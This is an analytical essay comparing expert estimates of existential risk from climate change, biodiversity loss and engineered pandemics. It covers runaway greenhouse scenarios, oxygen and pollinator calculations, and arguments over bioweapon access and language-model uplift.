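In a runaway greenhouse, the oceans start to evaporate, the water vapour traps more heat, and temperatures rise by hundreds of degrees until no complex life is left. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had hoped to dismiss this possibility completely. He found a paper concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause it unless the sun were brighter or the Earth closer to it. But he also learned of the "moist greenhouse", a less extreme version with around 40 °C of warming, which occurs in some models. He expected neither to happen, but could not rule them out as firmly as he wanted.

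Halstead argues that a runaway greenhouse would need at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, more than people could produce from recoverable fossil fuels. He also points out that the Earth has been more than 17 °C hotter several times without a runaway greenhouse. Ord finds the distant past less reassuring, because the continents were arranged differently and today's warming may be faster than any before it. Kemp, one of the sharpest critics of the low ranking, cites simple models in which a runaway or moist greenhouse seems possible, but he stresses how many assumptions they make and doesn't rest his case on either outcome.

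Frozen soil holds more carbon than humans have ever emitted, and so does the methane trapped in ice-like deposits under the sea floor. If all of this carbon escaped, it could cause more warming than burning fossil fuels, though Ord says scientists expect any large release to take many centuries. Halstead writes in the *Summary* of his report that thawing soil would add about 0.1 °C at the high end, and that most of the methane released under the sea would never reach the air.

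The feedback that most worries Halstead is the loss of stratocumulus, the low sheets of cloud that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In a model that Tapio Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel published in 2019, these clouds broke up at around 1,300 ppm, adding about 8 °C to the existing warming. The modellers cautioned that there were substantial uncertainties, and Kemp describes the model as basic. Halstead puts the threshold at 1,200 ppm and the total warming at about 13 °C, with the last 8 °C arriving within years to decades. He thinks it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die, and that the heat would last for millennia.

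Halstead finds it hard to construct a plausible scenario that reaches 1,200 ppm, while Kemp thinks concentrations could approach the threshold by the end of the century. The carbon dioxide concentration was about 415 ppm when Halstead wrote and has been rising by roughly 2.5 ppm a year. At that rate, it would take about 350 years to reach 1,300 ppm, so Kemp's timing requires emissions to grow enormously.

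But burning all recoverable fossil fuels might release enough CO2 to break up the clouds. Halstead's figure for that case is 7 °C of warming. At a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, this corresponds to about 1,400 ppm of CO2, which is above the level at which the clouds broke up in the model. The main protection against this kind of warming is therefore that people will probably leave much of the coal in the ground.

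**Lethal heat across all inhabited land.** Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that 10 °C of warming would probably make some parts of the world too hot for people to live outdoors. But coasts would warm less, and high plateaus such as Tibet are much colder to begin with. He looked at models with up to about 20 °C of warming and thought substantial areas would still be habitable, though he did not deny that it would be a terrible world.

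In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), for which Halstead did research, the philosopher William MacAskill considers 7 to 10 °C of warming. He expects severe heat stress and drought in poor tropical countries, which he calls "a colossal injustice", but finds it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse" (reproduced in Schliesser, 2022, *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*). He argues that farmers could adapt to some extent, temperate regions would suffer less, and frozen land further north would become available for farming.

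Halstead expects food production per person to be higher than today even at 4 °C of warming, because farming methods should improve faster than warming reduces yields. He thinks even 9.5 °C would not destroy farming worldwide. The 4 °C claim draws on many crop studies, although Halstead expects several major crops to have poor harvests at the same time more often. The claims about much higher temperatures are less well supported, since MacAskill himself says most research covers less than 5 °C of warming.

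Some serious and irreversible changes look likely much sooner than any of these routes. Kemp cites a review of 16 tipping elements, parts of the climate system that can keep changing by themselves once warming passes some threshold. It found that six were likely to tip at 1.5 to 2 °C. The world has already warmed by about 1.4 °C, and UNEP's 2026 report concludes that passing 1.5 °C is now unavoidable. The likely losses include tropical coral reefs and, over a long period, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets.

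Halstead worries that with more warming, West Antarctic ice could raise the sea by around 5 metres in a century, and the Atlantic current system that carries heat north could collapse. The modelled chance of that collapse is 1% to 5% with 4 °C of warming, which he thinks is probably an underestimate. The collapse would probably weaken the monsoons that farmers in India and West Africa depend on. Any of these would be a humanitarian disaster, but Halstead doesn't think known tipping points would make the planet uninhabitable after 2 to 4 °C of warming.

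### Why 1 in 1,000?

Each known route looks very unlikely, but Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate comes mainly from the possibility of some mechanism nobody has thought of. Scientists identified nuclear winter, for example, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, only in the early 1980s, nearly forty years after the first nuclear weapons. Ord thinks people in the 1950s were right to suspect that a nuclear war could end humanity even though they did not yet know how. Changing the climate faster than at almost any time in the Earth's history calls for similar caution.

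Halstead built several models of direct extinction from climate change and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Ord's estimate is at least a hundred times higher, though it covers only a century and also includes permanent collapse. They mostly agree about the known routes, so much of the gap must come from how much they allow for unknown ones. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that climate models are missing something enormous, and a 1 in 10 chance that it would be fatal. The risk would then be 1 in 1,000, and more work with the existing models would not reveal it.

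Ord's larger allowance is easier to defend because there is little research on extreme warming. Kemp cites a *Nature* survey of IPCC authors in which more than 60% of respondents expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100. Yet fewer than 10% of mentions of temperature rise in existing IPCC reports refer to 3 °C or more.

These estimates are also less independent than they look. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (2022), Ord based his figure partly on unpublished research by Halstead, who also worked on the background research for MacAskill's book. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. However, nineteen experts reviewed Halstead's later report, which provides some outside check on his work.

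Halstead calls climate change one of the world's most important problems and helped to set up a fund that supports climate charities. He says that engineered viruses, AI and nuclear war need attention more urgently, partly because, by his account, society spends about $1 trillion a year on climate change and vastly less on the other risks. Someone could therefore accept his low estimate of the extinction risk from climate change and still want governments to spend more on reducing emissions, as he does.

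### Does habitable land mean that people survive?

Kemp argues that Ord and MacAskill each answer an easier question than the one that matters. Ord asks whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, while MacAskill asks whether it would make large-scale farming impossible. Even if the answer to both is no, humans might still die out or civilisation might collapse.

Kemp is right that people need somewhere to live, but that having it does not guarantee they will survive. Ord defends his view by imagining that astronomers have found a planet with only a third of the Earth's land. He says nobody would think civilisation impossible there. This shows that a smaller habitable world could support a civilisation, but not that ours would survive the change. The inhabitants of that planet would have built their societies to fit it. On a rapidly warming Earth, billions of people would have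 to leave their homes while harvests failed, and some of the countries involved would have nuclear weapons.

This objection has much less force against the claim that direct extinction is unlikely. Even if warming and its effects killed nearly everyone, some survivors would probably live where the climate was still tolerable, and heat would not spread to them from elsewhere as a disease might. People with only stone tools survived the warming at the end of the last ice age, although it was slower and started from a colder climate. To show that extinction is likely, Kemp would need to explain what would kill the last groups living where they can still grow food.

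He offers a scenario in which several disasters do this together. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4 °C, and after a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. Nuclear winter stops the spraying, so the warming it had held back returns within decades. A modified smallpox virus also escapes from a laboratory, and the last human eventually dies in New Zealand. Climate change contributes throughout, but nuclear war and an engineered virus cause much of the death, and Ord's table lists those separately.

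Defenders of the ranking can therefore say that Kemp has described an indirect risk. Kemp rejects the distinction between direct and indirect risk because he thinks no single hazard is an existential risk by itself and that the outcome depends on how societies respond. His scenario gives a reason to doubt that the figure for direct risk covers everything that matters about climate change, but it does not show that the figure is wrong.

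His objection is stronger when the outcome is unrecoverable collapse, because survivors could have plenty of farmland and still lack the people or resources to rebuild industry. When Wiblin and colleagues interviewed Ord, Wiblin asked whether a world that could feed only a billion people might get stuck at a lower level of technology. Ord replied that the world had once held a billion people and kept developing, and that survivors would still know how modern technologies work. He agreed that the worry must become serious at some much smaller number, since ten people could not run an industrial economy. Nobody knows what that number is. Halstead agrees that extreme warming would make recovery harder, however many people survived.

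## Why is biodiversity loss placed low?

Ord gives "other environmental damage", which includes biodiversity loss, the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe as climate change, but he had much less research to go on. Kemp points out that neither the IPCC nor IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, directly addresses whether ecological breakdown could lead to a catastrophe on this scale.

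In *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, the EcoResilience Initiative, a group that looks for the best ways to protect biodiversity, describes three ways ecological breakdown might end humanity. A natural system that keeps people alive could fail, damage to one ecosystem could spread through food webs until little was left, or people could use up something they can't do without. The group thinks none of these is a serious threat. Its conclusion about human extinction is probably right, though some of its arguments are weaker than others.

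### Would the oxygen run out?

People sometimes worry that losing forests or ocean plankton would leave humanity without oxygen. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) lists oxygen production among the natural functions that decline with biodiversity.

*Et tu, O2?*, by the geochemist Wallace Broecker, explains that plants take about 2,000 years to make as much oxygen as the whole atmosphere contains. Animals, fungi and bacteria use up nearly all of that oxygen when they eat plants or break down dead ones. If photosynthesis stopped, they would soon run out of food, so the oxygen already in the air would last longer than 2,000 years.

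*Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology* (Keeling, Powell and colleagues, 2021) calculates that if photosynthesis stopped and all the organic matter in the world's vegetation, soils and permafrost decayed, the decay would consume 435 petamoles of oxygen. That is 1.2% of the 37,125 petamoles in the atmosphere (a petamole is 10¹⁵ moles, the unit chemists use to count molecules).

After that, oxygen would disappear only through slow reactions with rocks and volcanic gases. Catling and Zahnle (2003), in *Evolution of Atmospheric Oxygen*, estimate that natural processes add about 0.0184 petamoles a year, and that these reactions remove about as much. The air now contains 21% oxygen. Eight people in Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, were living with only 14% when its managers brought in more. Taking that as the limit, the atmosphere could lose a third of its oxygen, which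 would take:

**(37,125 ÷ 3 − 435) ÷ 0.0184 ≈ 650,000 years**

The uncertainty in the yearly rate gives a range of roughly 450,000 to 1.1 million years. Everyone would starve long before then, because nearly all food also comes from photosynthesis. Lack of oxygen is therefore not a plausible way for biodiversity loss to cause human extinction, and the food supply matters far more.

### Food without pollinators

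Alexandra-Maria Klein and colleagues reported in 2007 that crops that benefit from animal pollinators provide about 35% of the world's food production by volume. Crops that don't need pollinators provide about 60%, and the researchers did not assess the remaining 5%. Most of the crops that benefit from pollinators would still produce something without them, so losing all pollinators would eliminate less than 35% of food production. Marcelo Aizen and colleagues estimated in 2009 that this loss would reduce total crop production by about 5% in rich countries and 8% in poorer ones.

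If, much more pessimistically, every crop that benefits from pollinators failed completely, the remaining 60% of production would equal what about 4.9 billion people use today at the average rate. Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, wind pollinates maize, and farmers grow potatoes and cassava from tubers and cuttings. People could survive on these crops, though their diet would be monotonous.

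The losses would fall heavily on fruit, nuts and vegetables, so many people would lack vitamins, and the poorest would suffer most from higher prices. Relying on fewer staples would also make crop disease more dangerous, as happened with the blight in Ireland in the 1840s. The UK government thinks a collapse of production in two or more of the world's main farming regions would almost certainly raise global food prices significantly. Millions could die in a resulting famine without humanity coming close to extinction.

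### How many species do people need?

The best-known scholarly review of this question is Kareiva and Carranza's *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (2018). They accept that civilisation would end if all other species disappeared, and they find it plausible that losing 90% of them "could also be apocalyptic", though they say nobody is predicting either. They think the world might lose as many as half its species, but they can't see how that would end civilisation or even prosperity if the number of species in each place stayed about the same.

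According to Kareiva and Carranza, the number of species in a given place often stays about the same because species arriving from elsewhere replace the ones that vanish. Most of the evidence that ecosystems work less well with fewer species comes from small experiments, in which plants grow less or the soil holds fewer nutrients. Kareiva and Carranza do not claim that civilisation would survive any loss short of 90%. They don't discuss a loss of 70% or 80%, or calculate where the danger would begin.

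The EcoResilience Initiative does attempt a calculation and arrives at a much lower requirement of 5,000 to 100,000 species, or at most about 1% of those alive today. It assumes that each essential service, such as pollination or clean water, needs between 1 and 20 species. That gives roughly 90 to 160 species for each type of habitat, which the group multiplies by the 85 to 500 types in the world. It admits that its list of services is incomplete and that the estimate leaves out species that support the essential ones. It says that losing the other 99% would take thousands of years at current extinction rates.

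The estimate only describes how many species could provide these services if the right ones survived and kept thriving. Nobody will choose which ones survive, and a service could fail early if the few species that provide it died out. The designers of Biosphere 2 could choose almost everything they put inside, but Broecker says they made the soil so rich that its bacteria used oxygen faster than the young plants produced it. Trucks had to deliver more oxygen sixteen months into a two-year mission. A sealed building is far less stable than a planet, so this is weak evidence about the world's air, but it shows that capable people can badly misjudge an ecosystem.

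Counting species also misses the harm done when animals become rare without dying out. The EcoResilience Initiative itself says that a collapse in scavengers has killed hundreds of thousands of people. The best-known case is India, where vultures nearly vanished in the 1990s, leaving rotting carcasses to feral dogs and rats.

The group also cites the Netherlands, which is rich and stable with only 15% to 28% of its biodiversity left, depending on the measure. This shows that people can live well in a heavily altered landscape. But the Dutch, like the British, can buy food and animal feed grown elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do. The UK government says that Britain imports 40% of its food, and that South American soy makes up 18% of its manufactured animal feed.

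### Can a collapse spread?

When a disease killed starfish along the Pacific coast of North America, the sea urchins they fed on multiplied and stripped the kelp forests bare. The EcoResilience Initiative looked for the worst documented cases of this sort and found only six, none of which made neighbouring ecosystems collapse. It adds that volcanic eruptions and the American military's use of the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam destroyed whole landscapes without causing wider collapses, and that such places tend to recover within 40 to 80 years.

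These cases are good evidence that ecological damage usually stays local, but weaker evidence about a worldwide decline, because seeds and animals from healthy land nearby can restore a devastated area. Recovery would presumably be slower if the surrounding land were equally damaged. The group accepts that weakened ecosystems are probably more prone to collapse.

Kemp cites early findings that sudden changes in ecosystems often set off others, and that larger ecosystems may collapse faster once they start. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues suggested in a 2012 review, covered in Discover's *Are We Driving Earth to an Irreversible Tipping Point?*, that people could be pushing the entire biosphere towards a tipping point. Barry Brook and colleagues replied in 2013 that a single worldwide tipping point is unlikely, because the continents are only loosely connected ecologically and their ecosystems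 respond differently to the same pressure.

Brook's reply is convincing about damage that spreads from one ecosystem to the next, but many ecosystems could also fail together because the same warming, farming and pollution affect them all. For this reason, the UK government thinks ecosystems are likely to collapse at around the same time.

In ecology, an ecosystem collapses when it changes, perhaps irreversibly, into a different and usually poorer one, even if the land still supports life. If the Amazon rainforest collapsed, it would become a drier savannah. This would be a terrible loss and would disrupt rainfall over a much wider area, but people can live in a savannah. Ecosystem collapse would kill everyone only if the new ecosystems could not support even small groups of people anywhere on Earth. An artificial organism that could infect plants and animals everywhere, such as mirror bacteria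 built from reversed molecules, might come closer to causing this, but it would count as an engineered risk.

### Soil, fertiliser and water

The EcoResilience Initiative says that essential resources won't run out for thousands of years. But it also estimates that phosphorus, which crops need to grow, will last 1,000 years, and that half the world's soil has a lifespan of at least 1,000 years, which means the other half has less.

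These periods are still long, and people can extend them. Farmers can plant cover crops to rebuild soil, or add fertiliser and lime to poor ground. Phosphorus producers lose 30% of the material during mining and processing, so there is room to waste less. Factories take nitrogen from the air, where it is abundant, and could do so with solar power instead of natural gas. Rain replaces the fresh water people take from rivers, but many farmers are pumping groundwater much faster than it refills.

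Most of these solutions need working industry and trade. China and Morocco dominate phosphorus production, so a war or an export ban could cause a shortage centuries before the rock ran out. A society that lost its factories would also lose its synthetic fertiliser. This is a serious worry for a world of 8.2 billion people, because much of today's harvest depends on that fertiliser, but it is less serious for the survival of the species. Farmers fed about a billion people in 1800 without synthetic fertiliser, and a few million survivors would need only the best land.

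### The official warnings

The UK assessment, the most alarming recent official document on the subject, was due in October 2025 but came out in January 2026. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse* mentions reports that Downing Street delayed it, and The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds* says the government released it only after a freedom-of-information request.

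The UK government states with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse. It sees a "realistic possibility", which it defines as a chance of roughly 40% to just under 50%, that some ecosystems will start to collapse from 2030, including South East Asian coral reefs and northern forests, and that tropical rainforests will start to collapse from 2050. It has low confidence in these dates. The Amazon is likely to collapse once people have cleared 20% to 25% of it, if temperatures and fires also increase, and they have already cleared 17%. The true threshold could be higher or lower, and people may have crossed other thresholds without knowing it.

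The document lists crop failures, migration, pandemics and war among the expected results, but makes no claim about human extinction. The government describes it as a "reasonable worst case" and says it is not a scientific report, so it should not be read as a forecast of the most likely outcome.

The economist Partha Dasgupta made the broader case that people depend on nature in a 2021 review for the UK Treasury. He treats nature as an asset that people are running down, and the UK government cites him for the estimate that sustaining current consumption would take 1.6 Earths. People can consume that much for a while by using up forests, fish and soil faster than they recover. The figure shows that this can't go on forever, but it doesn't show when it must stop, and it is no reason to think everyone would die when it did.

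Prices are a poor guide to how much people need nature. Official statisticians valued the services that ecosystems provided to the United Kingdom in 2022 at £87 billion, or 3% of national income. Losing a small part of these services can cost little, but losing all of them would cost far more than 3% of income, because an economy without water or soil would not produce anything.

Earth scientists also warn that people have crossed several "planetary boundaries", which are proposed safe limits for human pressure on nine natural processes. People had crossed six by 2023, including those for biodiversity, climate and fresh water, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research added ocean acidification in 2025. These scientists don't claim to know exactly where disaster begins. Kareiva and Carranza saw little evidence for the original biodiversity limit, an annual loss of 0.001% of species,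 and found it hard to imagine data that could show where the real limit was.

Kareiva and Carranza did think that climate change, disruption of the water cycle and ocean acidification pose existential risks, because all three affect food and water, involve long delays and can make each other worse. Climate change had already crossed its planetary boundary when they wrote, and Earth scientists now count the other two as crossed. But carbon dioxide causes acidification as well as most of the warming, and warming disrupts the water cycle, so much of the danger from all three already belongs under climate change. Someone could therefore agree with Kareiva and Carranza about these risks and still rank the loss of species itself very low.

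### How much should unknown routes count?

Most of these writers agree that ecological decline will do great harm, but they don't name a direct way it would kill everyone. They disagree about what to infer from that. The EcoResilience Initiative thinks the threat is too small to deserve specific attention, even as something that worsens other existential risks. Kemp says nobody knows whether ecological disruption could lead to extinction, but there are enough reasons to take the question seriously. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 looks like a compromise between these views, and is probably mostly an allowance for dangers nobody has identified.

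The Initiative expects people to notice shortages and switch to alternatives, as they often have. Kareiva and Carranza agree that this works when the damage is quick and obvious. The London smog of 1952 killed 12,000 people, by their figure, and Britain soon passed pollution controls. They are more worried about changes that cause little harm for decades and then speed themselves up, because people may respond too late. They therefore call scientific ignorance the greatest source of existential risk from the environment, even though they think the probability of an apocalypse is "vanishingly small".

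Corey Bradshaw and colleagues report in *Underestimating the Challenges of Avoiding a Ghastly Future* (2021) that the mass of plants on land has halved since farming began about 11,000 years ago. The human population grew from a few million to billions over the same period, partly because people were replacing forest with fields. Humanity thrived through this enormous loss of nature, but that is only limited reassurance, because it doesn't show that humanity could get through another halving.

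Some allowance for unknown routes is therefore reasonable, and the Initiative seems too confident in leaving almost no room for them. But an unknown ecological danger would still have to reach people on different continents who depend on different crops and ecosystems. It would probably also take time. The UK government expects the Amazon's transition to last 50 to 100 years, and even that of South East Asia's coral reefs to take about 10 years. Some groups should be able to move or change what they eat in that time, which makes extinction hard to imagine. It is much less clear that they could rebuild an industrial civilisation with poorer soil and fewer species.

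## Why are engineered pathogens placed high?

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones, a factor of about 333. Other estimates also put the engineered risk higher, but the size of the gap varies. Respondents to the 2008 survey put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one, a factor of 40. In the later forecasting tournament, the factor was 100 among biosecurity experts and only about 6 among superforecasters.

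### Why natural pandemics rank low

To cause extinction by itself, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it reached. The worst pandemics in history killed a far smaller share of the world's population. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of Europeans, and Europe recovered. Diseases from Europe may have killed 90% of the people of the Americas. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, mention a worse local case, the Western Abenaki of north-eastern North America, who lost 98% of their population. The same death rate worldwide today would leave 164 million people alive.

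Evolution probably also limits the risk from natural pathogens, because natural selection favours those that spread, and a pathogen that kills its host quickly often spreads less. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

Ord relies mostly on humanity's long survival, which limits how high natural risks can be, though he is unsure whether modern travel and medicine have raised or lowered the danger overall. He expects most of the remaining risk to come from a collapse from which survivors never recover.

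The philosopher David Thorstad thinks even Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics lacks support. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he writes that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A reader replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 natural pandemics of every kind, some of them far deadlier than Covid. That is fair, but nobody knows how often the deadlier ones occur, so the reply doesn't support Ord's number. If that number is too high, the gap in risk between natural and engineered pandemics is even wider than he thought.

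### What intent and design might change

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that engineered pathogens pose more risk than natural ones because some people try to cause harm. Evolution doesn't select pathogens for killing everyone, whereas someone building a weapon might aim for that. He attributed little of the risk to scientists who make diseases more dangerous in order to study them, because their creations are not vastly worse than natural ones and would still be unlikely to kill everyone. He worried more about state weapons programmes and groups that want to end humanity, though those groups have far fewer resources than an army.

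No known disease has all the properties needed to cause human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that each property already exists in some disease, and that biotechnology might one day combine them. But a change that makes a pathogen more dangerous in one respect can weaken it in another, so it may be impossible for one organism to have them all, though nobody knows enough biology to be sure.

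Both sides cite the history of weapons programmes. At least one state ran an offensive biological programme in most years of the twentieth century. Ord emphasises that the Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height. Thorstad replies by citing a bioweapons expert, who judged that after twenty years it had not produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even a battle. This is good evidence that the work was very hard with the tools of the time, but weaker evidence about how hard it would be with the tools available in 2080.

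Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no sign that any state had tried to build a pathogen that threatened all of humanity. Ord suggests that a state might build one as a deterrent. This seems doubtful, because nuclear weapons already serve that purpose and are much easier to aim. The pathogen also couldn't deter anyone if it were kept secret, and a state that proved it had one might reveal enough for its enemies to prepare a defence.

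### The argument from access

Very few people want to kill everyone, and so far none of them has had the means. The argument from access is that the means are becoming easier to get. As laboratory tools get cheaper and skills spread, more people are able to cause a catastrophe, which makes it more likely that at least one of them wants to.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in every ten million people able to cause such a catastrophe would try to at some point in a century. If 1,000 people had the ability, the chance of at least one attempt would be 0.01%. With a million it would be almost 10%, and with 100 million an attempt would be nearly certain. The chance rises only because more people have the ability, since the proportion who would try stays the same.

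Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson made a formal argument in 2020 that people who each pose a tiny threat together make up most of the danger. Montague (2023) replies that a weapon with such large consequences would need a research programme big enough for intelligence agencies to notice. If Montague is right, the danger depends mainly on how many organisations could run such a programme in secret, and cheaper equipment may not increase that number much.

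Ord's main example of the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people in chemical attacks. Ord says it wanted to destroy humanity, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie, but Thorstad says this is false. The cult had several thousand members, including trained chemists and biologists, yet failed to make a working biological weapon. Biosecurity professionals who spoke to Olvera for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* also thought such weapons very difficult to make, and Olvera concluded that near-term AI may change this less than people fear.

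The argument also has a missing step, because wider access spreads techniques that already exist, and no technique for causing extinction exists. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* accepts this but expects that people will eventually learn how, just as nobody in 1900 knew how to cause a nuclear winter. If they do, the argument would depend on whether that knowledge spread faster than the defences against it, and the much larger number of people who work to prevent disease would also have the same cheap tools.

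### Can AI help a novice?

Ord added language models to the argument in 2024 because they might teach people skills that once took years to learn. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of this possibility were early and often speculative, and it found no immediate risk from the models then available.

AI models have since become much better at answering questions that used to require hands-on experience. The introduction to Wiblin's January 2026 interview with the researcher Richard Moulange cites a virology troubleshooting test on which AI models scored 45%, while leading human virologists scored 22% in their own specialities. But a person who gets good advice still has to carry out the laboratory work.

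A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether language models help laboratory novices carry out a series of virology tasks. One group had the internet and language models with their safety filters off, while the other had only the internet. According to *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, 5.2% of the group with AI completed the whole series, against 6.6% of the group without it. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

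This is evidence against the idea that those models could turn most beginners into competent virologists. But so few people finished that the trial can't rule out a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with a hundred people in each group would have detected the difference only about one time in three. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. If AI made no difference and a coin toss decided which group did better on each task, the AI group would still lead on at least four tasks about one time in five.

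The trial also used models from mid-2025 and tested beginners. Moulange thinks people with some existing skill get the most dangerous boost, and a result for novices may not apply to them. The result is even weaker evidence about extinction, which would require something that no expert can currently do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a smaller catastrophe, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Experts expected that risk to rise substantially if language models passed certain performance tests. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a disaster, but it would kill only about one in 80,000 people worldwide.

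### Three attempts at a number

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the best-known attempt to calculate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. They used three methods and described the results as rough guesses, useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

They took the first figure, 2% by 2100, directly from the 2008 survey. They thought the answers were probably subjective and unreliable, so they looked for something less dependent on opinion.

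For the second, they started with a risk assessment that put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in one kind of high-risk American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, and multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research happens in the United States. That gives a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe:

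**0.00016 to 0.008 × 1/10,000 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year**

The third method uses a pattern in the death tolls of past attacks and wars called a power law, in which the chance of an event falls by a constant factor each time its size grows tenfold. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons the factor is about three. Extending the pattern to 5 billion deaths gives:

**(5 × 10⁹)⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.000014**

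If there is one attack a year, and an attack this large has a 10% chance of eventually leading to extinction, the yearly risk is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Under the pattern for wars, a war has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing more than 5 billion deaths. If a new war starts every two years, with a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths and again a 10% chance of extinction, the yearly risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷.

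| Method | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| Survey of experts, to 2100 | 2% |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law for terrorism | 0.014% |
| Power law for war | 0.005% |
| Ord's estimate, for comparison | about 3.3% |

Ord's figure is about 240 times the highest calculated figure, partly because his definition also covers unrecoverable collapse. All of the calculated figures are lower than his 0.1% for climate change, so using them in his table would put engineered pathogens below climate change.

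That would compare a calculation with a judgement, though. Halstead's models of direct extinction from climate change gave a risk of at most about 0.001% over all time. The power-law figures are 5 to 14 times as high and cover only a century, while the research-accident figures range from about a sixth of Halstead's figure to eight times that figure. Calculated risks therefore still tend to be higher for pathogens than for climate change, but by a much smaller and less certain margin than Ord's factor of 33.

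The calculations depend heavily on guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary". The power-law estimate is even less reliable, because most recorded attacks killed nobody and the method assumes that the same pattern continues up to billions of deaths. Thorstad thinks these estimates are both poorly supported and far below Ord's.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard their 2017 estimates as conservative, since past data can't include technology that doesn't exist yet. They conclude that human extinction from biological weapons may be extremely unlikely but can't be ruled out. They also find that reducing this risk would save life-years at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary work on smaller biological attacks, though this result depends on giving great weight to future generations. By 2025 Snyder-Beattie put the risk at 1% to 3% within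 our lifetimes. He must be relying mainly on his expectations about future technology, because only the survey among the 2017 calculations gives a figure close to that.

### Could a pathogen reach the last survivors?

Many sceptics accept that an engineered pandemic could kill an enormous number of people. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* accepts this, and also that the long-term future is especially important. But it doubts that a pandemic would cause extinction, because some isolated groups would cut off contact as soon as they heard about it.

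If 100 isolated groups each had only a 5% chance of escaping infection, and those chances were independent, the probability that the disease would reach all of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The assumption of independence is weak because a failure that exposed one group could expose many, especially if someone were deliberately trying to reach them. A group that escaped might also be too small to last. Still, anyone who thinks extinction is likely needs to explain why so many separate groups would all die out.

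Another critic of *The Precipice* breaks the path to extinction into five steps. A pathogen able to kill everyone must be possible, people must become able to make it, someone must make and release it, public health measures must fail everywhere, and medicine must fail too. The average chance at each step, given the ones before it, would have to be about one half to reach Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. With 1 in 10 at each step, the total would be 1 in 100,000. This kind of argument can be misleading, because an author can make almost anything look improbable by adding steps, and a century leaves time for more than one attempt. Still, one half seems high for several steps, particularly the first and third.

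Countermeasures have improved since Ord chose his number. Before Covid, a new vaccine usually took many years to develop, but scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year. Ord is also excited about cleaner indoor air and sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, because both would work against new diseases. Thorstad cites an estimate that simple public health measures in Hubei, the Chinese province where Covid began, cut cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. But Ord was disappointed by how health agencies performed and how little governments spent afterwards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that better health systems would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but existential risk by only 1%, because an attacker would plan around those systems.

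Thorstad mainly objects that Ord never argues for his estimate of 1 in 30. Ord lists laboratory escapes, old weapons programmes and cheaper biotechnology, and asks what will happen when more people can cause a global pandemic. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but points out that none of them shows a way to kill everyone. He also notes that a long government-commissioned study of high-risk research modelled at most 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk.

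One reply is that today's amateur biology is a poor guide to what people will be able to do in 2085. Another is that biosecurity researchers avoid publishing detailed scenarios because someone might use them. This is a good reason not to publish them, but it means outsiders can't tell whether researchers are withholding an argument or don't have one.

Thorstad overstates his evidence when he says that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim. Readers objected that he had cited only a few groups, and the tournament's small panel of biosecurity experts gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, which is lower than Ord's figure but not negligible. Thorstad's argument is a strong reason not to treat 1 in 30 as established, but a much weaker reason to think the true risk is tiny.

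### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms, and no such organism exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one without convincing evidence that it would be safe.

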